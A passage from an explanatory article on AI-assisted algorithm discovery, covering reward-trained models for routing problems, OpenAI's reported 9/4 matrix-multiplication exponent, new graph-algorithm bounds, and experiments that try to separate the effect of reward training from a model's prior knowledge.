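so a tour 10% longer than the best possible earns 0.41. A separate penalty of −1 applies when the model repeats the same passage five times in a row.

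The 7-billion-weight version beat QwQ-32B, the model it had learned from, on these problems. The reward stage may not explain all of the improvement, because the program had thrown away QwQ-32B's wrong answers and the small model copied only the correct ones.

Computing this reward also requires the length of the best tour, so a solver had to handle every training example first. That was easy because the training tours had at most nine cities, which allow only 20,160 different tours. The tests went up to 20 cities. A model that reasons through 20 cities in words can't compete with Concorde, but Wang and colleagues aimed to improve reasoning in general, and they report gains in mathematics and coding. Their models produce answers to individual graphs, not new algorithms.

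RFTHGS, a 2025 system for truck routing, comes closer. It uses reward to train a small language model to write the step of a leading solver that combines two good sets of routes into a new one. The reward had stages, first for code that compiles, then for code that runs, and finally for code that beats the version experts had written. The trained model's code beat the experts' version on problems with up to 1,000 customers. That code runs without the model, but people wrote most of the solver it belongs to.

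### Matrix multiplication in n^2.25 steps

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is the most famous of the 2026 results. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in late September, OpenAI's collection of machine-generated mathematics included a method with an exponent below 2.258 for complex numbers. On 2 October, OpenAI released a method that reaches 9/4, or 2.25, using the behavior of polynomial multiplication in Strassen's theory of tensors.

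Outside researchers soon confirmed the method. Rafael Pass found an independent proof that constructs the algorithm, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system that allows division. They also showed that this kind of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4. Shpilka (2026) wrote out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. By the first section's standards, this is a discovery in the strongest sense, because people can write the procedure down without the model and have proved that it works.

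On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof by contradiction that no method can do better. If some method had a lower exponent, it could be used to compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Such a network can be built by sorting the list with a fixed series of comparisons, as in the routines that AlphaDev shortened. Repeating the compression would eventually make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows. The Lean version proves that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply. Strassen had already shown in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

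The theorem's lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications holds for every n, but it is weak for small matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices it is only 12, while AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 48. The 9/4 method doesn't speed up practical computing either, because its exponent describes only how the work grows for enormous matrices.

Little is public about the part that reward training played. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the October method to an unnamed internal model. OpenAI trains its reasoning models partly by reward, and the result of Lean's check on a proof could serve as one. But that doesn't show whether the model trained on this problem, as TTT-Discover would, or only searched with fixed weights, so the result can't count as evidence for any of the three ways of using a score.

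### New graph algorithms in 2026

The clearest new graph algorithm of the autumn finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n nodes, and many researchers had conjectured that no method could lower the exponent to any fixed number below 3. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted this in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

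Their key step is a faster way to detect triangles in a graph that has two groups of n nodes, a much smaller middle group of D nodes, and a list of pairs joining the two large groups. For each pair, the algorithm must decide whether some node in the middle group is a neighbour of both. If the list has n²/√D pairs, checking every pair against every middle node takes n²√D steps. With n = 10,000 and D = 100, that is 10 million pairs and a billion checks. When n is large and D is a suitable small power of n, Alman and Vassilevska Williams improve on both n²√D and n² by a power of n, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

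Shirobokov and colleagues cite the paper as an example of language models advancing algorithms, without describing what a model contributed. The citation is therefore weak evidence that AI found the algorithm and no evidence that reward training was responsible.

Other results affect graph problems indirectly. One is OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic, with its model Claude as co-author, published a Lean proof and an algorithm for 3-SAT (deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold) that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. Long-known translations between the problems turn this algorithm into exact algorithms of the same kind for vertex cover and independent set, but they are still far too slow to compete with the solvers people use.

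Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, dates the wave of new bounds to 6 October. Some of the improvements are very small. For multiplying two n-digit whole numbers, the bound fell from n log n to n(log n)^(1−δ), with δ at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A mathematical proof can establish a gain this small, but a search that rewards measured running time would never detect it.

### Reward or prior knowledge

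A clean experiment would run the same search, with and without reward, on two models that differ only in the information they have about the problem. Existing experiments vary either the reward or this information, not both, and they usually change other things as well.

Jiang and colleagues came closest, on the packing task. They varied whether the small model learned from reward and which large model wrote the code:

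| Small model | Model that writes the code | Packing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward | GLM-5.2 | 91.89 |
| Trained by reward | GPT-5.4 | 85.32 |
| Not trained | GLM-5.2 | 84.85 |
| Trained by reward | gpt-oss-120b | 83.19 |

Training the small model with reward added 7 points, while replacing the code writer, gpt-oss-120b, with GLM-5.2 added almost 9 without training the small model. That suggests prior ability matters at least as much as reward on this task, although a code writer's ability includes programming skill as well as knowledge of packing methods. The comparison is also fragile, because giving the trained small model a summary of a second earlier program lowered its score to 82.12, a bigger change than training made. On the graphics-chip task, training improved the time by only 2.5%.

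*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* compared two language models under the same scorer and evolutionary search. The best rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and those from Claude 4.5 Opus between 0.37 and 0.47. Because the setup was the same, the gap must come from the models or from luck, and with two runs each it looks too large for luck. The researchers also forbade standard ingredients such as a critic, to push the search towards unfamiliar rules. This prevents a model from copying those ingredients directly, but the model can still draw on everything else it has learned about training.

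*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve working reinforcement learning programs, with a separate search for each task. In 16 of the 17 best programs for one method and all five for another, the search had changed the critic's loss so that large errors count for less. This change may recur because such losses help on many tasks, but they are also a standard trick that a language model would suggest early. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

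In the same project, the gain depended heavily on the starting program. On nine tasks in simulated movement, the median gain was 20% when the search started from the researchers' own basic program and 2.6% when it started from a stronger public one. Much of the larger gain therefore probably came from catching up with what people already knew. The gains are also uncertain because scores can vary widely with the random seed. On one robot task, the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 with three seeds.

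Expert reviews also suggest that the model drew on prior knowledge. The organisers of the graphics-chip competition said that TTT-Discover's routine used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better. On one of the mathematical problems, the model long relied on linear programming, a standard optimisation method, following ideas from an earlier paper. It later improved its results by applying the method only to the constraints that were close to their limits.

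A better test would use an algorithm that people discovered recently. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends before 2025, when Duan and colleagues published their faster shortest-path method, and ask it for a method that beats Dijkstra's on graphs with few edges. One group of runs would train on reward and the other would only sample. Running the candidates wouldn't be enough to score them, because constant factors can hide the gain on any graph that fits in a computer. Researchers could instead check the claimed running time directly with a Lean specification that counts steps, like the ones for quantum programs. If only the runs with reward repeatedly found the method, and the others never did, the discovery could be attributed to the reward.
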